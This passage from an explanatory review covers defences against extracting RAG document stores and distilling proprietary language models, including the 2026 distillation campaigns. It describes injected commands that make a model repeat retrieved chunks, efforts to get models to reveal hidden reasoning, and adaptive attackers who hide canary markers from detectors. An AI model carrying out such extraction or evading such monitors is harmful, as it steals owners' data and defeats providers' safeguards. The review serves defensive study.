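Rewriting the query seems a gentler option. A language model rephrases each query before retrieval, which clarifies what the user wants and tends to strip out injected commands. In multi-query retrieval, the system writes several paraphrases, searches with each and merges the ranked results. Operators use both methods mainly to improve answers. Yao and colleagues tested both methods on systems running Llama 3.1, with 1,000 queries per attack. The table shows average coverage of four stores, in per cent.

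| Attack | Plain system | Query rewriting | Multi-query retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Thief | 15.2 | 57.9 | 40.8 |
| IKEA | 46.6 | 46.7 | 46.1 |
| RAGCrawler | 69.0 | 74.1 | 69.5 |

Neither change reduced coverage noticeably, and rewriting helped two of the three attacks. A clearer question retrieves more relevant documents for attackers as well as customers. RAG-Thief gained most because rewriting removed the command that had spoiled its searches. Coverage overstates this gain, since the language model has less reason to repeat the chunks without that command. But RAG-Thief did obtain more of the content, as the average similarity in meaning between the stolen text and the stored documents rose from 0.42 to 0.54.

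In *RAG-CT*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often attack queries leaked personal details such as names and phone numbers. On a medical data store with Llama 2 as the victim's model, rephrasing cut this rate from 72% to 43% for RAG-Thief queries, but the rate rose from 93% to 100% for Di Maio and colleagues' anchor attack.

### Changing what the retriever returns

With a similarity threshold, the retriever returns a chunk only if it is among the $k$ nearest and its cosine similarity to the query meets the threshold. For the shop's query about large refunds, a threshold of 0.5 would return chunks A (0.96) and B (0.80) but not C (0.28), even with $k = 3$.

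The threshold works best against queries that don't resemble ordinary language. In the benchmark, the similarity between queries and retrieved chunks clustered around 0.2 for the two word searches and around 0.4 for CopyBreakRAG (the later version of RAG-Thief) and IKEA. The table gives the benchmark's retrieval scores (distinct chunks as a percentage of all retrievals), averaged over the four stores. For the last column, the researchers also made each attack's queries differ from one another.

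| Attack | No threshold | Threshold | Threshold, more varied queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word search for random points | 56.9 | 28.7 | 36.8 |
| Greedy embedding attack | 60.9 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| CopyBreakRAG | 26.5 | 22.4 | 23.4 |
| IKEA | 24.5 | 31.3 | 36.5 |

It is unclear why IKEA's score rose. The threshold may turn weak matches into failed queries, which IKEA uses to return to the store's subject. Or it may have removed repeated chunks from the count, in which case IKEA did not necessarily retrieve more. On Chinese and Vietnamese medical stores, the threshold lowered IKEA's score by only about two points, while the greedy attack's score fell from 51 to 29 and from 39.5 to 19.5, respectively.

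Raising the similarity threshold to 0.5 or more brought nearly every attack close to zero, but the system also became much worse at finding relevant documents for ordinary questions as the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.7. An operator can't assume that another system's threshold will work, because encoders give different similarity values to the same pair of texts.

Retrieving fewer chunks per query limits every attack, whether or not it uses a command. On the COVID-19 papers, retrieving five documents instead of twenty reduced RAGCrawler's coverage from more than 60% to about 28%, though a larger query budget could recover some of that coverage. Honest users also get worse answers when the information they need is spread over several documents.

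Qi and colleagues found that attacks did worst on text stored in fixed-length chunks and much better on text converted into knowledge-graph facts. A short fact contains little besides the information itself, so each retrieved word reveals more. An operator who converts private records into a graph may therefore make them easier to steal.

RAG-CT, the defence that Lyu and colleagues propose, looks for suspicious patterns in the similarity scores. It rests on the idea that an honest query matches several records about equally well, while a query aimed at one person's details matches a single record far better than the rest. The system turns the top $k$ scores into shares $p_1,\dots,p_k$ with the softmax and calculates how evenly they are spread:

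$$\hat H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

This normalised entropy is 1 when all the shares are equal and falls towards 0 as one of them dominates. The system also calculates $\hat M$, the gap between the best and second-best scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It rejects the query if

$$\alpha(1-\hat H) + \beta \hat M \ge \tau$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights and $\tau$ is the alarm threshold.

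The entropy probably contributes less than it seems to. Even when the top three cosine similarities are as lopsided as 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, $\hat H$ is still 0.96. Unless the operator gives the entropy a very large weight, the gap has most of the effect.

In tests with 100 queries per attack and Llama 2 as the victim's model, RAG-CT cut the share of anchor-attack queries that leaked personal details from 93% to 8%. For two attacks with fixed query lists, the share fell to zero. The anchor attack still extracted 67 different chunks, compared with 212 without the defence, so RAG-CT is less effective for an owner who wants to protect the whole store.

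Lyu and colleagues report no false-alarm rate and no test against an attack adapted to the defence. A customer's question about one particular product or order may match a single record very strongly, which is the pattern RAG-CT treats as suspicious. An attacker who wants to copy the whole knowledge base would prefer each query to return several new chunks, so the pattern is a better sign that someone is trying to steal one person's details.

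*RAGFort* rearranges the index so that attackers find it harder to move from one topic to the next. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *RAGFort*, first embed the chunks with a ready-made encoder such as the open Sentence-BERT and use a clustering algorithm to group them by topic. They then train a new encoder that places chunks from the same group closer together and pushes different groups apart. The training minimises

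$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{\cos(z_i,z_p)/t}}{\sum_{a \neq i} e^{\cos(z_i,z_a)/t}}$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of chunk $i$, $P(i)$ is the set of other chunks in its group, and $t$ controls how strongly the largest similarities count.

In the handbook, chunks A and B would form a group about refunds, and C and D a group about the gate. Chunk A's cosine similarities with B, C and D are 0.94, 0.54 and 0.28. For chunk A with $t = 1$, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.46. If training reduced C's similarity with A to 0, the fraction would rise to 0.52 and the loss would fall. A query about refunds would then be less likely to retrieve a passage about the gate.

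Open encoders help the defender because this kind of retraining requires access to the encoder's weights, which a vendor's API doesn't provide.

### Controlling the answer

In the second half of RAGFort, a small draft model proposes the answer piece by piece, and a stronger reference model replaces a piece when the draft model's uncertainty is too high or the piece would reveal sensitive content.

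Simpler defences only instruct the language model. In the benchmark, most attacks that inject a command copied less text when the model was told not to reveal private text, and all six attacks copied less when it was told to summarise the chunks. With the summary instruction, the greedy attack's word-overlap score fell from 99 to 13 on the Vietnamese medical store and from 53 to 21 on the Chinese store. IKEA scored below 2 on both stores without any defence, so word overlap can't show whether summaries protect against implicit extraction. A summary that is useful to an honest user also gives an attacker the facts, and the honest user may miss details that it leaves out.

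Differential privacy would offer a mathematical guarantee. The operator adds randomness so that no single document has much influence on any answer. Formally, a system $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two stores $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one document and any set $S$ of possible answers,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

With a small $\varepsilon$, an attacker can learn very little about any one document from one answer. But useful answers often depend on one document. The shop's customer wants to know what chunk A says about refunds above 500 euros, and a system that would give nearly the same answers without chunk A can't provide that information.

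The guarantee also weakens with every query. Under the basic rule for combining queries, 1,000 answers with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each have a combined guarantee of only $\varepsilon = 100$, which is no practical protection, although finer accounting can give a better bound. Lyu and colleagues mention differential privacy and encrypted computation among the proposals for RAG systems. Encryption can hide documents from the computers that process them, but users must be able to read the answers, so an attacker who queries the system can read them too.

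### Markers hidden in the retrieved text

CanaryRAG is the most thoroughly tested of the defences designed specifically against extraction. Xie and colleagues borrowed the idea from software security, where a program places a known value, called a canary, beside memory that should not change. If the value changes, something has overwritten the memory, so the program stops.

CanaryRAG adds meaningless random strings to the retrieved chunks before the language model receives them. An ordinary answer should not contain these strings, but a model that follows a command to repeat its chunks will normally copy them too. The system checks each stretch of output together with the next before releasing it, because a string may run across the boundary. If it finds a string, it stops the answer.

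An attacker who knows about the markers could try to keep them out of the answer. To catch this, the system runs every query a second time, without showing the user the result, and adds an instruction to print the markers. A normal query doesn't interfere with that instruction, so if too few markers appear, the query is probably suppressing or disguising them, and the system raises an alert.

Xie and colleagues compared CanaryRAG with three other defences on systems modelled on those of Di Maio and colleagues, with 500 chunks in each store and up to 1,500 attempts per attack. The attacker knew the subject of the store and started with ten queries about it. A chunk counted as recovered if it matched the original closely in both wording and meaning. These are the percentages recovered:

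| Store and attack | No defence | Reranking | Summaries | RAGFort | CanaryRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, anchor attack | 97.4 | 95.0 | 76.0 | 50.2 | 1.6 |
| Medical, RAG-Thief | 73.4 | 72.4 | 65.4 | 37.8 | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia, anchor attack | 78.4 | 75.4 | 67.0 | 42.4 | 5.4 |
| Wikipedia, RAG-Thief | 49.6 | 48.0 | 10.4 | 37.0 | 8.8 |
| Biomedical, anchor attack | 71.0 | 70.6 | 43.0 | 53.8 | 0.4 |
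| Biomedical, RAG-Thief | 63.4 | 62.6 | 29.4 | 38.0 | 0.2 |

CanaryRAG reduced recovery by about 96% on average, even though the researchers let the attacks continue after each alarm. Reranking, which filters the retrieved chunks by relevance, had almost no effect. RAGFort reduced recovery by 40% on average, and plain summaries reduced it more in three of the six tests. Li and colleagues had claimed that RAGFort more than halves the share of entries recovered compared with earlier defences. The results from Xie and colleagues don't support that claim, although these researchers had an interest in their own method doing better.

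CanaryRAG had little effect on honest users. It wrongly stopped between 0.08% and 0.15% of their queries, and answer quality barely changed. Response times stayed about the same because the two runs happen at once. The second run increased the operator's computation to 1.9 times that of an undefended system, compared with 3.25 times for RAGFort and 4.8 times for summaries.

Xie and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers, who knew about the markers and tried to hide them in two ways. With only the first run, the system detected 51.8% of one kind of attempt and 23.4% of the other. With both runs, it detected 94.1% and 95.6%, compared with 99.2% for attackers who did not adapt. They ran this test only on the medical store and did not measure how much text an adaptive attacker could extract.

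The protection offered by a 94.1% detection rate depends on whether the misses are random. If they are, and the operator closes an account at the first alarm, an attacker would get about one undetected query for every 16 accounts. If a particular wording always escapes detection, the same rate offers much less protection. The test doesn't distinguish these cases.

Closing accounts at the first alarm would also be harsh on honest customers. At a false-alarm rate of 0.15%, an honest customer who sends 1,000 queries has a 78% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Waiting for several alarms close together would be fairer, and an attacker who doesn't adapt would still trigger them within a few queries.

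CanaryRAG offers no protection against implicit extraction. When a model answers an ordinary question in its own words, nothing prompts it to copy the markers, and nothing in the question suppresses them in the second run. Xie and colleagues set this threat aside, arguing that targeted questions are an extremely inefficient way to rebuild a store. Such questions don't produce an exact copy, but the substitutes built from RAGCrawler's answers could still handle 38% to 53% of the test questions. Implicit extraction is the more serious threat to an owner whose facts are worth more than their wording.

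### Watching the whole session

Yao and colleagues conclude that an implicit attack shows in the sequence of queries rather than in any single query. They suggest query provenance analysis, which traces how an account's queries build on one another, but they have not tested it against RAGCrawler.

An operator that logs every retrieved chunk can measure exactly how much of the store each account has reached. On the medical conversations, RAGCrawler covered 70% of a 1,000-document store in 568 queries. Few honest customers would reach that much of the store, since most come back to the same few subjects. This monitoring doesn't require recognising a command or finding copied text, so it could work against both explicit and implicit extraction.

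Extraction is harder to detect in a large store. IKEA's 256 queries could reach less than 1% of a store of 112,000 medical conversations, too small a share to stand out. The operator would have to compare accounts and look for those that keep reaching new chunks at an unusual rate, but a support agent or researcher who uses the system all day might look similar. An attacker could also split the queries among several accounts, and providers of proprietary models also have trouble linking such accounts.

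A daily query limit would slow the attacker. At 100 queries a day, RAGCrawler would need six days to cover 70% of the medical store, and the anchor attack's full run of 4,305 rounds would take at least 43 days. Honest users who send many queries would also reach the limit. Slowing an attack is most useful if the documents go out of date quickly or someone reviews the logs in the meantime.

Operators can find out how exposed they are by attacking their own systems. RAGCrawler runs well with a small open model, so a hospital can test its assistant without sending patient records to another company. The hospital can then measure how coverage and the extraction rate change when it lowers the number of retrieved chunks or adds a filter.

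### Proving that a copy exists

If extraction succeeds anyway, the owner may want to prove it. Xie and colleagues cite a method that adds watermarked documents to a store so that the owner can later recognise the data in another system. The owner asks a suspected copy about those documents and checks whether the watermark appears in its answers.

Watermarking can work even if the attacker takes only part of the store. If an attack reaches half the documents and the owner has marked ten at random, the chance that it misses all ten is about one in a thousand. However, an attack that reaches a marked document may not copy the mark. An explicit attack copies the wording and probably the watermark with it, while an implicit attack retrieves a paraphrase, which may lose a mark that depends on word choice.

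A decoy built around an invented fact would survive paraphrasing better, but it could mislead honest customers who ask about it. Adding false facts to a knowledge graph, so that a stolen copy gives wrong answers, has the same problem. Filtering out the false facts before answering protects customers, but it also protects an attacker who receives only the filtered answers. Altering the graph makes more sense against someone who steals the database itself.

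## Defences for proprietary models

A company that rents out a language model cannot keep parts of it from some users, as an operator can with a document store, because every customer pays to use the same model. The company can try to recognise attackers, reveal less in each answer, make its answers less useful for training, or mark them so that it can later identify a model trained on them. Much of the research on these defences assumed smaller and less sophisticated attackers than those AI companies described in 2026.

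### The campaigns reported in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting answers from its Claude models to improve their own. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Even the smallest campaign was more than 15 times as large as the 2026 experiments on copying chat models, which used at most 10,000 queries.

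Anthropic based the attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, matching observations by other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic noticed, and it moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic described this evidence but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check it.

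Other accusations were similar. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*).

In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to obtain the protected reasoning that the company's models write before answering and that customers do not see. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on two days in July, and that the number of users had reached 15,000 when OpenAI stopped the campaign on 28 July. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster"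 of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but offered no technical evidence and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further details for security reasons.

The broadest accusation came the same month, in a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) on large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. The US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They also called distillation the core of the firms' development strategy, which they inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This is weak support for the claim, because the number of answers a firm collected does not show how much its models gained from them.

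Some of the advisory's details are also inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, GPT-5 in August of that year, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that anyone can download and run without an account.

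Neither Anthropic's February announcement nor CyberScoop's article includes a reply from an accused firm, although CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment. Outside observers have mostly questioned the effect of the campaigns. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* focuses on how much performance Chinese laboratories gain from American models. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models. Anthropic has a stake in the answer, since it used its announcement to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Several companies have reported large-scale collection, so some of it very probably took place, but its contribution to the resulting models is still unknown.

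It is also unknown who or what wrote the queries. Anthropic describes "large volumes of carefully crafted prompts" without specifying whether people, templates or a language model produced them. Just Security reports that, according to OpenAI, DeepSeek employees wrote code to access American models, but code that sends queries does not necessarily write them. Many of the prompts to Claude were variations on one instruction, which either a template or a language model could produce. Another aim was to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for further training, so Claude may have written some of the material. The accused firms all develop open models, so they would have had a query generator available, but none of this shows that they used one.

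### Judging one query at a time

In the simplest form of detection, the provider decides whether each query looks like one an ordinary customer would send. Krishna and colleagues tested this in 2019 against their own attacks, which used random words and altered Wikipedia text. They trained a classifier on the victim model's internal values, which only the provider can see, to separate real queries from altered Wikipedia text. The API would then answer suspicious queries at random, so the attacker would learn nothing from them. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

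| Task | Altered Wikipedia text | Random words | Real queries with shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 99.3 | 99.1 | 87.4 |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 98.8 | 99.9 | 99.7 |

The classifier detected kinds of nonsense that were not in its training data, though it did less well on shuffled sentence pairs. Even an error rate of 0.7% would matter to customers. If errors fell equally on real and fake queries, an honest customer who sent 1,000 queries would get about seven random answers.

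In another test, the victim was a question-answering model trained to recognise when a passage does not contain the answer. It classified 97.2% of the random-word queries and 78.6% of the Wikipedia queries as unanswerable, which left the attacker with few useful answers. The victim scored 80.4 overall on its test questions, compared with 64.3 for the copy trained on Wikipedia text and 48.8 for the copy trained on random words. But Krishna and colleagues expected this defence only to slow an attack, because the attacker can see these classifications and allow for them.

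Both defences work because the queries are nonsense. Krishna and colleagues recommended the classifier only for tasks where attackers cannot easily collect real queries, and a language model removes that difficulty by writing fluent questions on almost any subject. A classifier trained on nonsense has not learned to flag them. The provider could train a new one to recognise text written by a language model, but it could also flag the many honest customers who use language models to write their prompts.

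Anthropic encountered the same problem with real traffic. Its example of a typical prompt from the campaigns is an instruction to analyse data rigorously and explain the reasoning, which any business customer might send. To detect such an attack, a provider has to look at many queries together.

### Patterns across queries and accounts

PRADA, which Juuti, Szyller and colleagues published in 2019, was an early method of this kind. For each new query, the provider measures the distance to the most similar earlier query from the same client. In ordinary use, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. The attacks of the time produced many queries by altering earlier ones in regular steps, which distorted the curve. The provider raises an alarm when the distances fail a statistical test for this shape. PRADA detected all the attacks its developers tried on image classifiers, without false alarms.

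Varied queries from a language model may not leave such regular steps. PRADA also needs enough queries from one client to form a curve. Anthropic's February figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which might be enough. Over the two days of OpenAI's campaign, the average was four prompts per user, too few for any statistical test to reveal much, so the provider first has to work out which accounts belong together.

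Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts through shared payment methods, identical traffic patterns and coordinated timing. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for accounts that use far more than their subscriptions would suggest, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large business. They also recommend comparing records between model providers and cloud platforms, because one campaign can use several of them.

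Once the accounts are linked, the provider can analyse their queries as a single series. Anthropic considers three features typical of extraction: a huge volume of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and content that closely matches what is most valuable for training a model. An attacker can make the structure less repetitive by using an open model to phrase the same request in thousands of ways. This does less to hide the volume and content, because an attacker who wants a model's coding ability still has to send a great many coding tasks. The provider can also use a text encoder to group rewordings of the same request, and can examine payment records and timing, which do not depend on wording.

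Some honest customers send queries that resemble an attacker's. A company labelling a million product reviews sends huge numbers of repetitive queries, as does a researcher running a benchmark. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that distillation is also a legitimate technique, which makes safeguards difficult to balance. Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that companies had had mixed success in monitoring for misuse in general, and that they have to weigh prevention against easy access to their products.

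According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), OpenAI bans whole networks of linked accounts, between thousands and tens of thousands a week. Anthropic found that new accounts replaced banned ones, so a high number of bans could mean either that the defence works or that attackers keep coming back.

### Withholding the reasoning

A provider can also give every customer less to copy. Hiding a classifier's probabilities hardly hindered the attacks by Krishna and colleagues, but a modern model's reasoning reveals much more, because it shows each step towards the answer and an attacker can train a copy to take the same steps. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore show customers a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text.

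Anthropic measured how much worse a copy performs when it is trained on summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full reasoning, 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* for the financial news site Wallstreetcn. Models trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. Models trained on summaries scored 71.8%, nearly nine points lower, but still fixed most of the faults. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a similar advantage for exact reasoning when it trained models on coding and defensive security tasks.

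Hiding the reasoning only helps if the model cannot be persuaded to reveal it. OpenAI tests this with six attacking models that try different approaches. O'Shei reports that the share of successful attempts fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, the 16,000 prompts of July would have yielded about 8,600 pieces of reasoning from the older model and 32 from the newer one. However, OpenAI chose the attacks it tested, and a new kind of attack might succeed more often.

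OpenAI's API deletes the model's hidden reasoning from a conversation if the user edits an earlier message, and classifiers scan the instructions the model sends to other programs for leaked reasoning. Anthropic no longer lets new API accounts edit the conversation history for its newest models. It also blocks extraction attempts with a two-stage classifier, which by its own figures blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Accounts that keep attempting extraction face tighter usage limits and have to pay for the blocked requests.

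In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated from "early evidence" that the company's new methods together reduce the data attackers harvest by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that this figure measures the number of reasoning tokens extracted, which Anthropic said was 10 to 100 times lower than before. The estimate therefore covers hidden reasoning, not the ordinary answers that an attacker can still collect. A provider can also count only the extraction it detects, so undetected attacks would make the reduction look larger than it was. The range is also wide, since an attacker keeps ten times as much data after a 90% reduction as after a 99% reduction.

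These safeguards have drawbacks for both providers and customers. According to 许, Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and some developers had to change their software. Anthropic also warned that attackers will move to less protected models if other companies do not adopt similar safeguards. O’Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an autonomous program is going wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI still provide summaries of the reasoning, but customers cannot check whether a summary leaves out an important step.

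### Answers that teach a copy less

A provider can alter its model's output, rather than hide it, so that a copy learns less from it. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly changing the answers sent to suspected attackers.

Antidistillation sampling, a method from 2025, does this while the model is writing. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next token from a list of probabilities. The provider shifts these probabilities towards tokens that would make a copy worse if it trained on them. If $p(v)$ is the model's own probability for token $v$, and $\Delta(v)$ estimates how much training on $v$ would raise the copy's error, then the new probability is

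$$p'(v) = \frac{p(v)\,e^{\lambda\Delta(v)}}{\sum_{u} p(u)\,e^{\lambda\Delta(u)}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the change. The provider does not know which model the attacker is training, so it calculates $\Delta$ on a stand-in. An open model is a sensible choice for this, because the attacker has probably started from one too.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and the model can continue a sentence with either of two tokens. The first has $\Delta = 0$ and the second, which would harm a copy, has $\Delta = 1$. If their original probabilities are 60% and 40%, the new ones are 36% and 64%. If they are 99% and 1%, because the second token would be a mistake, the new ones are 97.3% and 2.7%. The method therefore changes the text most where several tokens are plausible and least where one is clearly right. Its developers reported that copies learned much less from the altered reasoning, while the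 model remained useful.

The errors still add up over a long text, so a provider has to choose between protection and quality. A provider that already hides its model's reasoning can alter only the final answer, and it can't change the answer much without misleading the customer. Changing the style would also do little against an attack like Model Leeching, which trains the copy only on the bare answers.

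The agencies advise restricting the changes to suspected attackers. This protects most customers, but those wrongly suspected get subtly worse answers and may never find out, whereas they could complain about a blocked request. Attackers may be more likely to notice, since the agencies also report that the accused firms test the quality of the answers they collect for signs of such countermeasures.

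### Marking the answers

A watermark can help a model's owner prove that it was copied, but does not prevent copying. In Krishna and colleagues' test, the API gave deliberately wrong answers to a random 0.1% of queries and stored those queries and answers. A model trained on the API's answers memorises some of these mistakes. The owner can later send the same queries to a suspected copy and count how many of the wrong answers it repeats.

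For the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the attack used 392,702 queries, so the list would contain about 393 planted answers. A copy trained for ten passes over the data repeated 87.2% of them, and one trained for three passes repeated 52.8%. A copy trained on unmarked answers gave the planted answer 2.8% of the time.

An owner might send a suspect 20 of the planted queries and treat 14 or more matches as proof. The 2.8% rate would be too low a baseline for an innocent model, because it comes from a copy that had learned the victim's true answers to the same queries. A model from another company might disagree with the victim much more often on such odd text. To be safe, the owner can compare the suspect with a model that guesses at random among the three possible labels.

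| Suspect | Chance of a match per query | Expected matches in 20 | Chance of 14 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked copy, ten passes | 87.2% | 17.4 | 99% |
| Marked copy, three passes | 52.8% | 10.6 | 9% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 6.7 | 0.09% |
| Unmarked copy | 2.8% | 0.6 | practically 0 |

The test would wrongly flag a random guesser about once in 1,100 attempts and detect the thoroughly trained copy almost every time, but it would usually miss the copy trained for three passes. The number of queries matters as much as the strength of the watermark. With all 393 queries, the three-pass copy would produce about 207 matches against 131 for random guessing, a difference far too large to be chance.

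The watermark only slightly reduced the copy's accuracy on the normal test, which was 77.8% without it, 77.3% with it after three passes and 76.8% after ten. For the question-answering task, the copy repeated only 5.7% of the planted answers exactly after three passes but 74.7% after ten. Honest customers receive one wrong answer in a thousand, which may be acceptable for sorting text but hardly for medical or legal questions.

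Krishna and colleagues do not consider watermarking a complete solution. The owner can test a copy only if the attacker makes it available, and an attacker who expects a watermark can try to remove it. A watermark that relies on a list of exact queries also suits a classifier better than a chat model, because a copy of a chat model may train on each answer only once or twice.

A chat model can carry a watermark in its choice of words instead. At each step, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the model favours one of them too slightly for a reader to notice. The owner can detect the watermark by counting the favoured words. A copy trained on such text picks up some of the preference. In 10,000 words of a suspect's output, about 5,000 would be expected to come from the favoured halves, and a count of 5,200 or more would occur by chance about once in 30,000 tests. Sander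 and colleagues showed in 2024 that detection can work even if only 5% of the copy's training text carried the watermark, provided the owner can download the suspect's weights. Firms that publish their models, as those in the advisory do, are therefore easier to test.

Embedding services need another method, because they return vectors and not words. In EmbMarker, from 2023, the provider picks a set of moderately common words as triggers and a secret vector $t$. If a text has the embedding $e$, the customer receives

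$$e' = \frac{(1-q)\,e + q\,t}{\|(1-q)\,e + q\,t\|}$$

where $q$ rises from 0 to 1 with the number of triggers in the text. Most texts contain few triggers or none, so their embeddings hardly change. With $e = (1, 0)$ and $t = (0, 1)$, for example, a text with $q = 0.5$ gets the vector (0.71, 0.71), and its cosine similarity to $t$ rises from 0 to 0.71. A copy trained on the vectors learns the same shift. To test a suspect, the owner embeds some texts full of triggers and some without any, and checks whether the first group lies closer to $t$.

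Later researchers found that an attacker could detect and remove a single secret vector, and proposed using several. The test also assumes that the copy's vectors have the same coordinates as the provider's. Tamber and colleagues copied OpenAI's and Cohere's encoders, and the copies worked about as well with shorter vectors of their own, which cannot be compared with $t$ directly. To test such a copy, the provider would instead have to check whether its vectors for texts full of triggers are unusually close to one another.
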